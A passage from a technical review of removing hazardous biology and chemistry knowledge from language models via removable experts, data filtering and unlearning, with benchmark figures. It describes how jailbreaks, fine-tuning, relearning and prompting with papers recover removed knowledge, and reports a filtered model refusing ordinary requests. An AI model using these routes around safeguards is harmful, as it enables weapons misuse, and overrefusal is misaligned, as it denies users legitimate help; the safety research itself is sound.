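# What a language model loses when hazardous knowledge is confined to removable experts

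## How knowledge is confined to part of a model, and how the loss is measured

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from a large body of text. It stores what it learns in its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The text includes virology papers, chemistry textbooks and computer security manuals, so a model that can help a researcher develop a vaccine may also be able to help someone build a weapon. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, call this the dual-use dilemma, because releasing the model invites misuse and withholding it forfeits the benefits.

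Developers usually handle hazardous knowledge by training the model to refuse dangerous requests, or by screening requests and answers with a second program. Both methods leave the knowledge in the model. Rathi and Radford (2026) point out in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that people can still extract it with jailbreaks (prompts that get round the refusals) or fine-tuning (a short round of further training). Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are harder to protect because users can remove any safeguard outside the model.

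A developer can also steer the hazardous knowledge into one known part of the model during training, then delete that part before releasing the model to the public. Vetted users get a copy that retains it. What else the model loses depends on how it is built and, to a large extent, on what one measures.

### The mixture-of-experts layer

An ordinary, or "dense", model uses every parameter in every layer to process each token. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) described a layer that holds up to thousands of small subnetworks, called experts, and runs only a few of them for each token, so that the model can store far more without doing much more arithmetic per token. Models built this way, called mixture-of-experts models, are now common. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) lists one open model that runs 8 of the 128 experts in each layer for each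 token, and another that runs 4 of 32.

A token reaches the layer as a list of numbers, *x*. A small component called the router multiplies *x* by a matrix of learned weights, which gives one score *r* per expert. The layer keeps the *K* highest scores and ignores the rest. It turns the kept scores into positive weights that add up to 1, runs the chosen experts, and adds their outputs in those proportions:

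$$y=\sum_{i\in \mathrm{TopK}(r(x))} g_i(x)\,E_i(x),\qquad g_i(x)=\frac{e^{r_i(x)}}{\sum_{j\in \mathrm{TopK}(r(x))}e^{r_j(x)}}$$

Here $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert *i* and $g_i(x)$ is its weight.

For example, a router might give four experts scores of 1.2, 3.0, 0.4 and 2.0. With *K* = 2, the layer uses experts 2 and 4, which have the highest scores, and weights their outputs by 0.73 and 0.27. If expert 2 returns 10 and expert 4 returns 20 (real experts return long lists of numbers), the layer outputs 0.73 × 10 + 0.27 × 20 = 12.7.

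If the developer now deletes expert 4, the router uses its next choice, expert 1. The weights become 0.86 and 0.14, and if expert 1 returns 4, the layer outputs 9.2. The developer wants this change if the token came from a paper on viral genetics, but it is unintended damage if the token came from a cookery blog that happened to rely on expert 4.

A developer who wants virology knowledge confined to an expert that can be deleted has to impose that separation, because ordinary training does not produce it. Shazeer and colleagues saw experts specialize by syntax and meaning, but they also had to add a penalty to spread the work evenly, because the router tended to send most tokens to the same few experts. Roland and colleagues cite evidence that learned routers do not reliably separate whole subjects. Experts also replace only the feed-forward block of each layer. Every token still passes through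 the attention mechanism, which relates tokens to one another and can store knowledge too.

A simpler design has no learned router. The developer adds a group of neurons, here called a module, for each hazardous subject and switches each module on or off as a whole. The layer's output is the sum of the outputs of the main block and the modules that are on.

### Deciding what learns from what

The developer must decide which text counts as the target domain (the hazardous subject to be removed), which parameters may learn from that text, and which parameters to delete at release.

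Methods differ in how finely they label text. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) gave special treatment to just 20 virology-related tokens, such as the ones for "virus" and "genome". In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) labelled whole Wikipedia articles by topic. With finer labels, less of the harmless text around a dangerous passage is treated as dangerous, but someone has to produce those labels.

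The tool for the decision about parameters is gradient masking. In normal training the model makes a prediction, the training program computes how wrong it was (the loss, *L*), and then works out for every parameter which small change would reduce the error. These suggested changes make up the gradient. Gradient masking multiplies each by a number that depends on the text:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta-\eta\, m\,\nabla_\theta L$$

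where θ is a parameter, η is the step size, and *m* is 1 if this text may change this parameter and 0 if it may not. When a virology paper comes up, *m* is 1 for the target experts and 0 for everything else. The rest of the model still takes part in predicting the paper's next word. It just doesn't learn from it.

Methods differ in where they apply the mask. Cloud and colleagues blocked the gradient at the outputs of chosen neurons during the backward pass, which also changes what earlier layers learn. Shilov and colleagues let the backward pass run normally, then zeroed the updates to the protected parameters. They consider this less disruptive to wanted abilities and better at confining the target knowledge, since the earlier method let some target text affect parameters outside the reserved part.

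Masking on target text is not enough. If general text can still use the target experts, general ability will come to depend partly on them, and deleting them will damage it, as in the cookery blog example. Shilov and colleagues therefore switch off the reserved parameters while the model trains on text they are confident is harmless. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) does the equivalent in a mixture-of-experts model by setting the target experts' scores to minus infinity on general text. This keeps them out of the top *K*, so the remaining experts have to learn to handle general text without them.

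Labels are never complete, so some virology text will go unmarked. Cloud and colleagues argue that confinement can still work because of an effect they call absorption. Once training on the marked text has built virology features in the reserved part of the model, those features also help predict the unmarked text. The error on that text is then already small, so training on it changes the rest of the network less. This is the main theoretical advantage over leaving marked text out of the training data, where the whole model learns from every missed document.

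Excision means removing the target experts or modules, or setting them to zero. Jin and colleagues also remove the rows of the router's matrix that score the deleted experts. The full model is the one with the target experts in place, and the excised model is the same model without them.

Two rival methods serve as yardsticks. Data filtering leaves target-domain text out of training altogether. It is very hard to undo, since the model never learned the material, but it produces one model per training run: a developer who wants five combinations of permitted subjects has to train five times. Unlearning starts from a finished model and changes its parameters until it stops showing certain knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, did this by minimizing a sum of two terms,

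$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

in which the first pushes the model's internal activity on hazardous text towards that of a novice and the second penalizes any change on ordinary text. The number α sets how much forgetting the developer will give up to protect everything else.

A low score after removal may mean that the knowledge is gone or only that it is hidden. Researchers tell the two apart with a relearning test, in which they train the model further and measure how much of the knowledge returns. Roland and colleagues train on about half a million tokens from the removed subject and record the best recovery. Shilov and colleagues count the tokens the model needs to match one that had nothing removed. Even a data-filtered model will learn the subject given enough text, so a result means little without the number of tokens used in retraining.

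### Four costs and three comparisons

"Capability cost" covers several losses, and different people bear them.

General ability is everything far from the target domain: arithmetic, law, French, writing code. Every user of the excised model notices if it drops.

Adjacent knowledge is legitimate science close to the target, such as general biology when the target is virology. Students, doctors and most working biologists depend on it. Some of this loss is close to deliberate. Li and colleagues sort knowledge into levels, with general biology at the safe end, bioweapons at the dangerous end, and expert-level virology in between. They remove the middle level to put the dangerous one out of reach, so much of what they remove is not weapons knowledge. They try to spare defensive material such as biosafety protocols. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) also raises the concern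 that removing dual-use knowledge can leave blind spots in the model's own safety mechanisms.

Any shortfall in the full model's quality affects the vetted users who rely on it. If target text may change only a few experts, everything the full model learns from virology papers has to fit into those experts. It could end up worse at virology than a normally trained model, which would defeat the purpose of keeping it for virologists.

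The developer also needs extra computing power, labelling and engineering. Labelling is easy to underestimate because somebody has to build a classifier that sorts a very large body of text by subject. Its mistakes either let hazardous text through or label harmless text as hazardous. Roland and colleagues concede that their method adds complexity that leading developers may prefer to avoid.

A reported loss also depends on the baseline. Suppose an ordinary model scores 80 on a test of general knowledge, a data-filtered model scores 79, and a model with reserved experts scores 78 with the experts in place and 77 after excision. The loss after excision is one point measured against the same model with its experts in place, two points against the data-filtered model, and three against the ordinary model. Vetted users, who keep the experts, still lose two points relative to the ordinary model.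 All of these figures are correct, but a paper that reports only the smallest will make its method look better than it should.

### The measures

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is the usual test of whether a model has lost the target knowledge. Li and colleagues had specialists write multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber weapons, with four options each, so guessing scores 25%. Their first version had 4,157 questions. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on unlearning, describes a version with 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. The test is a proxy because publishing truly dangerous questions would help attackers, so its questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of the dangerous knowledge. Li and colleagues checked the biology part against 122 questions they had held back as too sensitive, and accuracy was similar on both.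 A low score suggests that a model lacks what a weapon-maker would need, but a high score is weaker evidence of danger, since the model may be unable to put the facts together.

Suppose an excised model gets 382 of the 1,273 biology questions right, or 30%. If it knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, its score is *k* + 0.25(1 − *k*), so *k* is about 7%. By the same formula, a model that scores 80% knows about 73% of the answers. Because guessing alone yields about 25%, the raw score makes removal look less complete than it is.

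Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) is the usual test of what a model can still do after the experts are removed. Its test set, from *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), has 14,079 four-choice questions across 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, with at least 100 in each. A fall from 82.0% to 80.5% would mean about 211 more wrong answers. Virology is one of the 57 subjects, so when it is the target domain, a small part of any MMLU loss is intended.

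Small experimental models do too badly on such exams for the scores to mean much, so researchers often report the loss directly. The loss, measured in nats, is the average over all tokens in a test text of minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If the loss on chemistry papers rises from 2.50 to 2.55 nats, the typical probability on the right token has fallen by about 5%, since $e^{-0.05}\approx 0.95$. Loss can exaggerate how much knowledge was removed, because a model may give extremely low probabilities to a few technical words after excision, which raises the average even though most of the knowledge is intact. Shilov and colleagues recalibrate the outputs after excision to guard against this.

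A rise of 0.05 nats is hard to judge on its own, because late in training a model needs a great deal of extra computing power for a small improvement. The compute ratio translates loss into training effort. Roland and colleagues train an ordinary reference model on all the data, record its loss on each subject as training goes on, and fit a curve $L_i(s)$ for the loss on subject *i* after *s* steps. Running the curve backwards gives the step at which the reference had any given loss. For a model $\mathcal{M}$ the ratio is

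$$\mathrm{CR}_i(\mathcal{M})=\frac{L_i^{-1}(\text{loss of }\mathcal{M}\text{ on subject }i)}{L_i^{-1}(\text{final loss of the reference on subject }i)}$$

If the reference model trained for 100,000 steps and the excised model's loss on virology equals the reference model's loss at step 40,000, the compute ratio is 0.4. A low ratio is desirable on virology but would be a serious drawback on general biology.

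The fitted curve is roughly a power law, with loss proportional to $s^{-\alpha}$, so when α is small, a slight increase in loss lowers the compute ratio substantially. With α = 0.1, a loss 2% above the reference's gives a ratio of $1.02^{-10}$, or 0.82. With α = 0.05, the ratio is 0.67. A compute ratio of 0.9 on general text may therefore correspond to a difference that few users would notice, even though it is equivalent to losing a tenth of the training compute.

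Compute slowdown is the reciprocal of the compute ratio. If a model does no better on a subject than an ordinary model trained with a fiftieth of the computing power, the slowdown is 50-fold and the compute ratio is 0.02. *Expanding proven isolation techniques to high-risk capability domains*, a grant proposal on the research-funding site Manifund, explains its own figures this way. The two measures match only approximately across papers, because Roland and colleagues invert a fitted curve for a reference of fixed size, while Rathi and Radford interpolate on a logarithmic plot of loss against compute.

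### How an average hides a loss

Most papers give a single figure for MMLU. The change in that figure is a weighted sum over subjects,

$$\Delta=\sum_{s=1}^{57}\frac{n_s}{N}\,\Delta_s$$

where $n_s$ is the number of questions in subject *s*, *N* is the total, and $\Delta_s$ is the number of points lost in that subject. A subject with 100 questions has a weight of 100/14,079, or 0.7%. If accuracy on it collapsed by 50 points, the overall score would fall by 0.36 of a point, which most readers would take for noise.

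Knowledge adjacent to the hazardous knowledge spans several MMLU subjects but makes up a minority of the questions, so the overall score can hide a large loss in it. By Jin and colleagues' count, ten biology and health subjects supply 15% of the questions. If a model lost 12 points on those ten subjects and half a point on everything else, its overall score would fall by 0.15 × 12 + 0.85 × 0.5, or about 2.2 points. Jin and colleagues' biology experiments show a similar but less extreme pattern. The ten subjects account for 57–75% of the drop, so their scores fell roughly four to five times as far as the average.

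A test of conversational quality can miss even more of the damage. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) reports significant damage to adjacent knowledge in unlearned models, although their scores on MT-Bench, a conversational benchmark, stayed fairly stable. Scoring nearby subjects separately is the obvious remedy, but with 100 questions and accuracy around 80%, the margin of error is about eight points either way. Pooling several related subjects reduces that margin.

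### Why some of the cost may be unavoidable

Let *H* be the set of facts and skills that a dangerous task requires, and *W* the set that legitimate work requires. To block the task, a developer must remove something in *H*. If part of *H* lies outside *W*, removing that part can in principle block the task without affecting legitimate work. If all of *H* lies inside *W*, any removal that blocks the task also removes something legitimate work requires, whatever the training method.

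Biology seems to fall between these cases. Cloud and colleagues observe that biological knowledge includes much of what a weapon-maker would need. Every removal method targets the rest, but removing it helps only if the model cannot infer it from what it still knows. They worry that a model trained without any bioweapons text might still infer enough from general biology, and that filtering broadly enough to prevent this would leave it useless at biology. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* makes the related point that harmful abilities can emerge from combinations of individually beneficial knowledge. A more capable model can presumably infer more of what was removed, so the developer would have to remove more of *W* as models improve.

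Removal can still be useful when it is incomplete, because a person who must supply the missing steps needs more expertise and more time. How useful it is depends on the subject. Li and colleagues built a chemistry section for their test but chose not to unlearn chemistry, because they were unsure that the benefit outweighed the damage to general ability.

Besides this overlap in the knowledge itself, neural networks add a second overlap because they store unrelated or loosely related things in the same parameters. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how hazardous and benign science share vocabulary and reasoning pathways, so an update aimed at one spreads through shared weights and degrades the other. A better method can help with this second overlap. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) compared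 models that differ in how tangled their internal structure is. At equal levels of forgetting, the most tangled models lost about four times as much wanted ability as the least tangled under two unlearning methods, but only 1.3 times as much under a third.

Confining knowledge to removable experts is an attempt to reduce only the second overlap. Cloud and colleagues say in a footnote that removing a capability may necessarily harm whatever is entangled with it, and that their method plausibly makes this trade-off more efficient. Comparing the method with data filtering gives a rough way to tell the two overlaps apart. A data-filtered model never had hazardous knowledge mixed into its parameters, so any weakness in general biology comes from the missing text, including harmless text that the filter discarded by mistake. If an excised model is weaker still, the extra loss comes from the method,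 and better localization could recover it.

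## Filtering weapons-related text out of the training data

A filtered model has no experts to delete, because it never trained on the target domain. The natural baseline is an ordinary model of the same size, trained for equally long on the unfiltered data, and nearly all the published figures use this baseline.

Shilov and colleagues, working on biology, and Roland and colleagues, working on separate modules, both compare their methods with filtered models. If a model loses almost nothing when the text is left out, and the effect lasts, removable experts need some other advantage, such as the ability to serve vetted users from the same training run.

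### Deciding which documents to discard

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tried filtering out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compares six ways of scoring a document for harmfulness. The method that used the least compute looked for hazardous names from a prepared list. The one that used the most had large models judge the document, for example by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet written rules and asking whether the document broke them. Another fine-tuned a much smaller language model on labelled examples.

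To grade these classifiers the team needed documents with known labels. It had none, so it had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write some. The model produced harmless documents by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, and a version willing to answer anything produced harmful ones from WMDP questions. The grade was the F1 score,

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where the precision *P* is the share of flagged documents that really are harmful, and the recall *R* is the share of harmful documents that the classifier flags. Sonnet with written rules reached 0.96 and the small model 0.94.

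Running Sonnet over the whole corpus would have cost too much, so Chen and colleagues scanned everything with the small model and tried Sonnet as a second step. The two-step filter failed, as a model trained on its output did slightly better on hazardous questions than one trained on unfiltered text. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic ones. A good score on labelled examples evidently doesn't guarantee a good filter, so anyone who relies on such a classifier, including developers who want to route text to reserved experts, has to train a model to find out whether it works.

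In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a two-stage filter for biology text. They used a language model to compile a list of 6,178 specialist terms from 15,231 papers on dual-use biology. The first stage keeps any document that contains fewer than two of these terms, which is more than 90% of documents. The rest go to a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents. Building and running both stages added only 0.83% to the computation required for training.

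### What the general tests register

Chen and colleagues trained their models in pairs, one on filtered and one on unfiltered text. They drew the filtered set from a larger pool so that both models saw the same number of examples. They give the model size only as "medium". At their chosen threshold, filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8% (±0.4 points each). This removed 2.9 of the 8.7 points by which the unfiltered model beat chance, which is the 33% reduction in their summary. They found no significant drop in performance on prose, code, mathematics, MMLU as a whole, or the MMLU questions on chemistry and biology.

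The result is encouraging, but the test was mild. After correction for guessing, the unfiltered model scored about 12% and the filtered model about 8%, so most of what was already a small amount of knowledge survived. Stricter thresholds were available, and when the filter was too aggressive, the damage was mainly in chemistry and biology.

O'Brien and colleagues removed more knowledge, and from more knowledgeable models. Their models had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens, with extra scientific and instructional text in a final phase of 50 billion. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part of WMDP, so a raw score well above the 25% expected from guessing can overstate a model's knowledge. They therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly without being shown the question, and kept 868. As a harder check,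 they used a completion format, which presents each answer separately and compares the probabilities the model assigns to them.

| Filter in main training | Filter in final phase | Hazardous biology, 868 questions | Hazardous biology, completion format | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Word list | Word list | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
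| Word list | Both stages | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages | Both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |
| Both stages | Word list | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% | 56.2% |

In the completion format, the filtered models do about as well as guessing. On the multiple-choice questions, they retain either some knowledge or some skill at spotting the right option. Filtering lowers MMLU scores by 0.1 to 1.8 points.

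The filtered models' slightly higher averages in the last column come largely from one test, LAMBADA, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. In the best case, the LAMBADA score rose from 47.1% to 54.1%, which accounts for nearly all of that model's gain in the average. LAMBADA has little to do with biology, so a seven-point change suggests that these models differ by more than their knowledge of viruses. A difference of about a point on MMLU is therefore hard to attribute to the filter.

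A concentrated loss is equally hard to rule out. If the whole 1.7-point drop under the strictest filter fell on MMLU's ten biology and health subjects, scores on those subjects would have fallen by about 11 points, with no change elsewhere. O'Brien and colleagues treat high-school and college biology as a separate category of knowledge worth keeping, and they claim that filtering caused no apparent net degradation only for abilities outside biology.

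### The harmless text that goes with it

The word list puts adjacent knowledge at risk because it includes terms such as "bioinformatics", "memory B cells" and "Taq DNA polymerase", an enzyme that laboratories routinely use to copy DNA. When the list is the only filter, it removes any page with two such terms. On labelled test documents, the list flagged 98% of the hazardous ones, but only 44–58% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. That share is presumably lower in ordinary web text, where hazardous documents are much rarer.

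Filtering with the list alone removed 8.4% of the documents in main training. When O'Brien and colleagues added the classifier and removed only documents it rated more likely hazardous than not, the figure was 0.94%, so the classifier would have spared roughly nine in ten of the documents that the list removed. They chose to err on the side of removing too much. In the final phase of the milder version, they replaced the removed documents with ones that the list had flagged but the classifier had cleared, which kept the amount of scientific text about the same. A developer who has already used all the good text available can't make that substitution and might see a larger loss.

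One way to save harmless text is to filter smaller pieces. Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens. They used medicine as a stand-in for weapons knowledge, because their models were too small to show any dangerous ability, and biology as the adjacent subject to preserve. One page in their data praises a hydroponic farm for using little water and mentions *E. coli* and salmonella in passing. A document filter must keep or discard the whole page, whereas a token filter can remove just the few words about disease.

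The filter changes the training objective to

$$L=-\sum_t m_t \log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position *t*, $x_{<t}$ is the text before it, and $m_t$ is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. This is close to gradient masking with no reserved experts, in that no parameter learns to predict the marked tokens. In the milder version, loss masking, the model still reads those tokens as context for later words. In the stricter version, removal, a placeholder replaces them.

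Labelling every token is harder than labelling documents. Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognizable topic. They found 600 medical features and marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, then extended the mark to neighbouring tokens with weaker activity. They then trained a small classifier on these labels and used it to classify tokens across the whole corpus. The classifier's F1 score was 0.894 on held-out web text. When they flipped some labels at random, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering significantly less effective.

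In the largest models tested, with 1.8 billion parameters, removing tokens caused a compute slowdown of more than 7,000-fold on medical text, compared with about 30-fold for removing documents. If training compute grows with the square of model size, as it roughly does when developers balance size against training text, a 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to an ordinary model with about 21 million parameters, and a 30-fold slowdown to one with about 330 million. The smallest model in the main series had 61 million parameters, so the 7,000-fold figure seems to come from extending the trend line to models smaller than those trained. It is better treated as evidence of a very large slowdown than as a precise multiple.

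After further training to answer exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly reduced scores in biology and left other subjects unchanged, and document filtering did about as well on everything Rathi and Radford wanted to keep. The evidence that token filtering is less damaging comes from a separate series of 521-million-parameter models, in which they varied the share of tokens removed from 3% to 50%. For any given loss of medical knowledge, token filtering harmed biology less than document filtering did. More aggressive filtering made the models worse in all areas.

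Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, repeated the comparison with models of up to about a billion parameters, and their figures are less favourable to tokens. They also tested RMU, a version of Li and colleagues' unlearning method, and a method of their own that adds active suppression to document filtering. Every 50 training steps, it takes one step in the direction that makes the model worse at predicting a batch of the discarded medical documents. The results for the largest model, as changes from an unfiltered one, were:

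| Method | Loss on general text | Loss on biology answers | Loss on medical answers | Tokens needed to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | −0.02 | +0.44 | +1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | +0.06 | +1.01 | +3.04 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +0.06 | +1.13 | +4.69 | 0.15 million |
| Document filtering with suppression | +0.01 | +0.59 | +4.09 | 2.09 million |

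Under both kinds of filtering, the biology loss is about a third of the medical loss, and the two filters' ratios are also close at the three smaller sizes. On this evidence, the token filter removed more medicine and more biology in the same proportion. Glarou and Jaggi fixed the strength of each filter instead of matching the amount of medicine removed, and they scored answers to exam questions instead of running text, so the two papers don't flatly contradict each other. Still, Glarou and Jaggi's results give a reason to doubt that finer filtering generally spares adjacent knowledge.

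Suppression did better, and its biology loss was only a seventh of its medical loss. At the smallest model size, however, it harmed biology more than either filter did. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that small models may not yet represent medicine and biology separately enough for a method to harm one without harming the other.

The loss on general text barely changes in any row, so a reader who looked only at that column would conclude that all four methods leave the model's capabilities almost intact.

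Missing knowledge also changes how a model behaves. Rathi and Radford's filtered models usually answered health questions anyway, often by making things up. One described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Because a developer would want such a model to decline, the researchers trained theirs to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. Models with medical tokens removed learned this well and refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones, a problem that would affect every user and that no knowledge test would detect.

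### Relearning, and knowledge supplied in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models by fine-tuning them on 24,453 papers related to the hazardous questions, going through the papers twice for a total of 305 million tokens. The models resisted the attack for all 10,000 steps. The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, a form of unlearning that scrambles the model's internal activity on hazardous text. Circuit breaking failed quickly, even when they fine-tuned on harmless Wikipedia articles. They concede that 10,000 steps is not much training, since the attack took about 17 hours on two processors. They expect the text to be harder to obtain than the computing power, because the WMDP questions and papers cost over $200,000 to assemble.

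The relearning column in Glarou and Jaggi's results isn't directly comparable with the results from O'Brien and colleagues, because the two tests measure different things. O'Brien and colleagues counted correct answers to questions about specific facts. Glarou and Jaggi, like Rathi and Radford, measured how well the model predicts medical papers, which probably improves as soon as it picks up the vocabulary and style of the journals. Glarou and Jaggi's document-filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens to catch up with an unfiltered one, but their unfiltered model was also small, so there was less to catch up with. The ranking of methods within each study is still informative. For Rathi and Radford's largest models, undoing RMU took 13 times fewer tokens than undoing token removal, but only 1.5 times fewer than undoing document filtering.

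A user can also get around the gap without any training, by putting the missing knowledge in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of hazardous-biology papers, then tested models with the abstract (open-book) and without it (closed-book). The filtered models did well on the open-book version. Circuit breaking blocked this, because it disrupts the processing of such text wherever it comes from, and combining it with filtering made up for the weaknesses of each. None of the defenses they tested withstood fine-tuning and open-book prompting together.

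How much this matters depends on what the user would have to supply. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the right paper with a search tool could read it themselves, so the model adds little. That reply is convincing when the user needs one fact from one abstract, but weaker when a capable agent searches by itself, reads hundreds of papers and combines them, because the person may be unable to do that work. Rathi and Radford raise the same possibility, and add that a model without the knowledge has to reason about it at length in writing, which gives monitoring software more to detect.

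The same objection should apply to a model with its hazardous experts removed. Deleting the virology experts removes what the model learned about viruses in training, but the rest of the model can still use a virology paper in its prompt, so neither method has an obvious advantage here.

The open-book result also suggests another way to serve vetted users. O'Brien and colleagues propose that a company that keeps its model on its own servers could give only trusted users access to a database of dual-use knowledge. Rathi and Radford propose making a fully capable copy of a filtered model by training it on the missing text, which they expect to be reasonably cheap for the developer but still quite expensive for an attacker. Either approach would weaken the argument that only removable experts avoid a second full training run. Neither paper compares its approach with a model that had the knowledge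 from the start, so it is unclear how well either would serve vetted users.

### Chemistry

Most of the evidence so far concerns biology or medicine. It may not apply to chemical weapons, the one WMDP hazard that Li and colleagues chose not to unlearn, because they doubted the benefits would outweigh the drawbacks.

Their account of how a chemical attack proceeds helps explain the doubt. It has five stages: obtaining materials, making the compound, purifying and checking it, transporting it unnoticed, and deploying it. Several of these draw on ordinary chemistry. Deployment, for example, requires an understanding of vapour pressure, solubility and density, which any introductory course covers. Removing that knowledge would make the model much less useful to students. Other parts, such as how to evade the controls on buying chemicals, have little legitimate use, so a filter could target them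 with much less harm to the model's usefulness. Such a narrow filter would leave the chemistry itself, and someone would have to judge whether the missing steps were enough of an obstacle to an attacker.

The unlearning that Li and colleagues carried out gives some idea of what to expect. In a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on hazardous biology fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, while overall MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Accuracy dropped greatly in virology and computer security but held up in college biology and computer science. The model lost knowledge of the legitimate subjects closest to the hazardous ones, including introductory material that nobody had meant to remove. For chemical weapons, the closest subject would be general chemistry, or a large part of it.

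Later studies have removed hazardous chemistry, at least as WMDP measures it. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tested several methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model:

| Method | Hazardous chemistry before attack | Hazardous chemistry after fine-tuning attacks | MMLU without related subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 47.8% | 68.2% |
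| RMU | 27.5% | 46.0% | 67.6% |
| Their own method (TAR) | 28.4% | 27.1% | 56.5% |

RMU lowered the MMLU score by only 0.6 points, but further training restored nearly all the chemistry knowledge. TAR simulates such attacks during training and adjusts the model to withstand them. The chemistry knowledge stayed suppressed, but the MMLU score fell by 11.7 points. The model's chemistry knowledge was modest to begin with, since a score of 47.8% implies that it knew about 30% of the answers, after allowing for guessing. The chemistry section also has only 408 questions, so each score has a margin of error of four or five points.

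The last column has a more serious limitation. Tamirisa and colleagues excluded the MMLU subjects related to each hazard. This makes sense if the aim is to check for damage to unrelated abilities, but the result then leaves out general chemistry, where the damage is most likely.

More recent unlearning papers have the opposite problem. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) covers all three WMDP hazards and uses overall MMLU to measure what the model retains. *Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) does much the same across three hazard domains. General chemistry is such a small part of an overall score that a collapse in chemistry performance would barely change it.

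The filtering experiments leave a similar gap. O'Brien and colleagues labelled chemistry documents as text to keep when they trained their classifier, so their work doesn't test the removal of chemical-weapons knowledge. Chen and colleagues come closest to the right measurement, because they filtered out chemical-weapons text and tested ordinary chemistry. But they pooled the hazards, and they also pooled chemistry with biology as "Natural Science", so a stable score in biology could obscure a loss in chemistry.

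None of these studies reports separate scores for hazardous chemistry and general chemistry. This would be easy to fix, because MMLU already has chemistry questions at high-school and college level. Until someone does, the claim that removing chemical-weapons knowledge does little damage to the model's other knowledge is an extrapolation from biology, and the overlap between hazardous and general chemistry gives some reason to expect more damage.

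### Filtering in released models

Several developers have said that they filter harmful material out of their training data. O'Brien and colleagues cite public documents covering Google's Gemma 3, Meta's Llama 4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and several OpenAI systems, including o3 and the open-weight gpt-oss models. They write that none of these documents gives precise details of what the developer filtered, how, how much, or how it judged the result. Chen and colleagues describe a filtering experiment but don't say whether Anthropic trained any released Claude model on text filtered this way.

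Disclosure does not seem to have improved much since. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that model cards, the documents developers publish with a release, often omit how much data was filtered and how much computing power the filtering used. Without those figures and scores from a matching unfiltered model, nobody outside the company can tell how much the filtering reduced the model's abilities. Even a released model with a good chemistry score might have scored higher if its training data had included the missing text.

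The experiments can't fill this gap on their own, because their models are small compared with current releases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) accepts that filtering works against some unwanted abilities, but lists high costs, filtering errors and harm to data quality as the difficulties with very large datasets. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few documents the filter misses.

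## Confining biology to removable parameters during training

Every filter misses some hazardous documents, and the main argument for confining knowledge instead is that it tolerates such mistakes. The first experiments showed some of this tolerance, but also a large loss of general ability.

### The first version and its damage

Cloud and colleagues call their procedure Expand, Route, Ablate. They add neurons to some layers of an untrained network, train it so that chosen text mainly changes the added neurons, and then delete those neurons. Deletion disrupts the rest of the network, so they finish with a few steps of training on general text.

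The first experiment used a 28-million-parameter model and a collection of simple children's stories. The researchers tried to remove the model's ability to predict stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodland, which made up about a fifth of the collection. When every such story was labeled, data filtering resisted retraining best. When some labels were missing, the routed model lost more of its ability to predict woodland stories than the filtered model did, and it was still worse at predicting them after retraining on 64 of them. But it also got worse at predicting all the other stories, especially when the researchers routed more text.

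They then moved to a 700-million-parameter model and routed their 20 virology tokens to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. The losses, in nats, were:

| Test text | Before deletion | After deletion | After brief retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers linked to WMDP's biology questions | 2.60 | 4.28 | 2.78 |
| Educational web pages | 2.93 | 4.86 | 2.96 |

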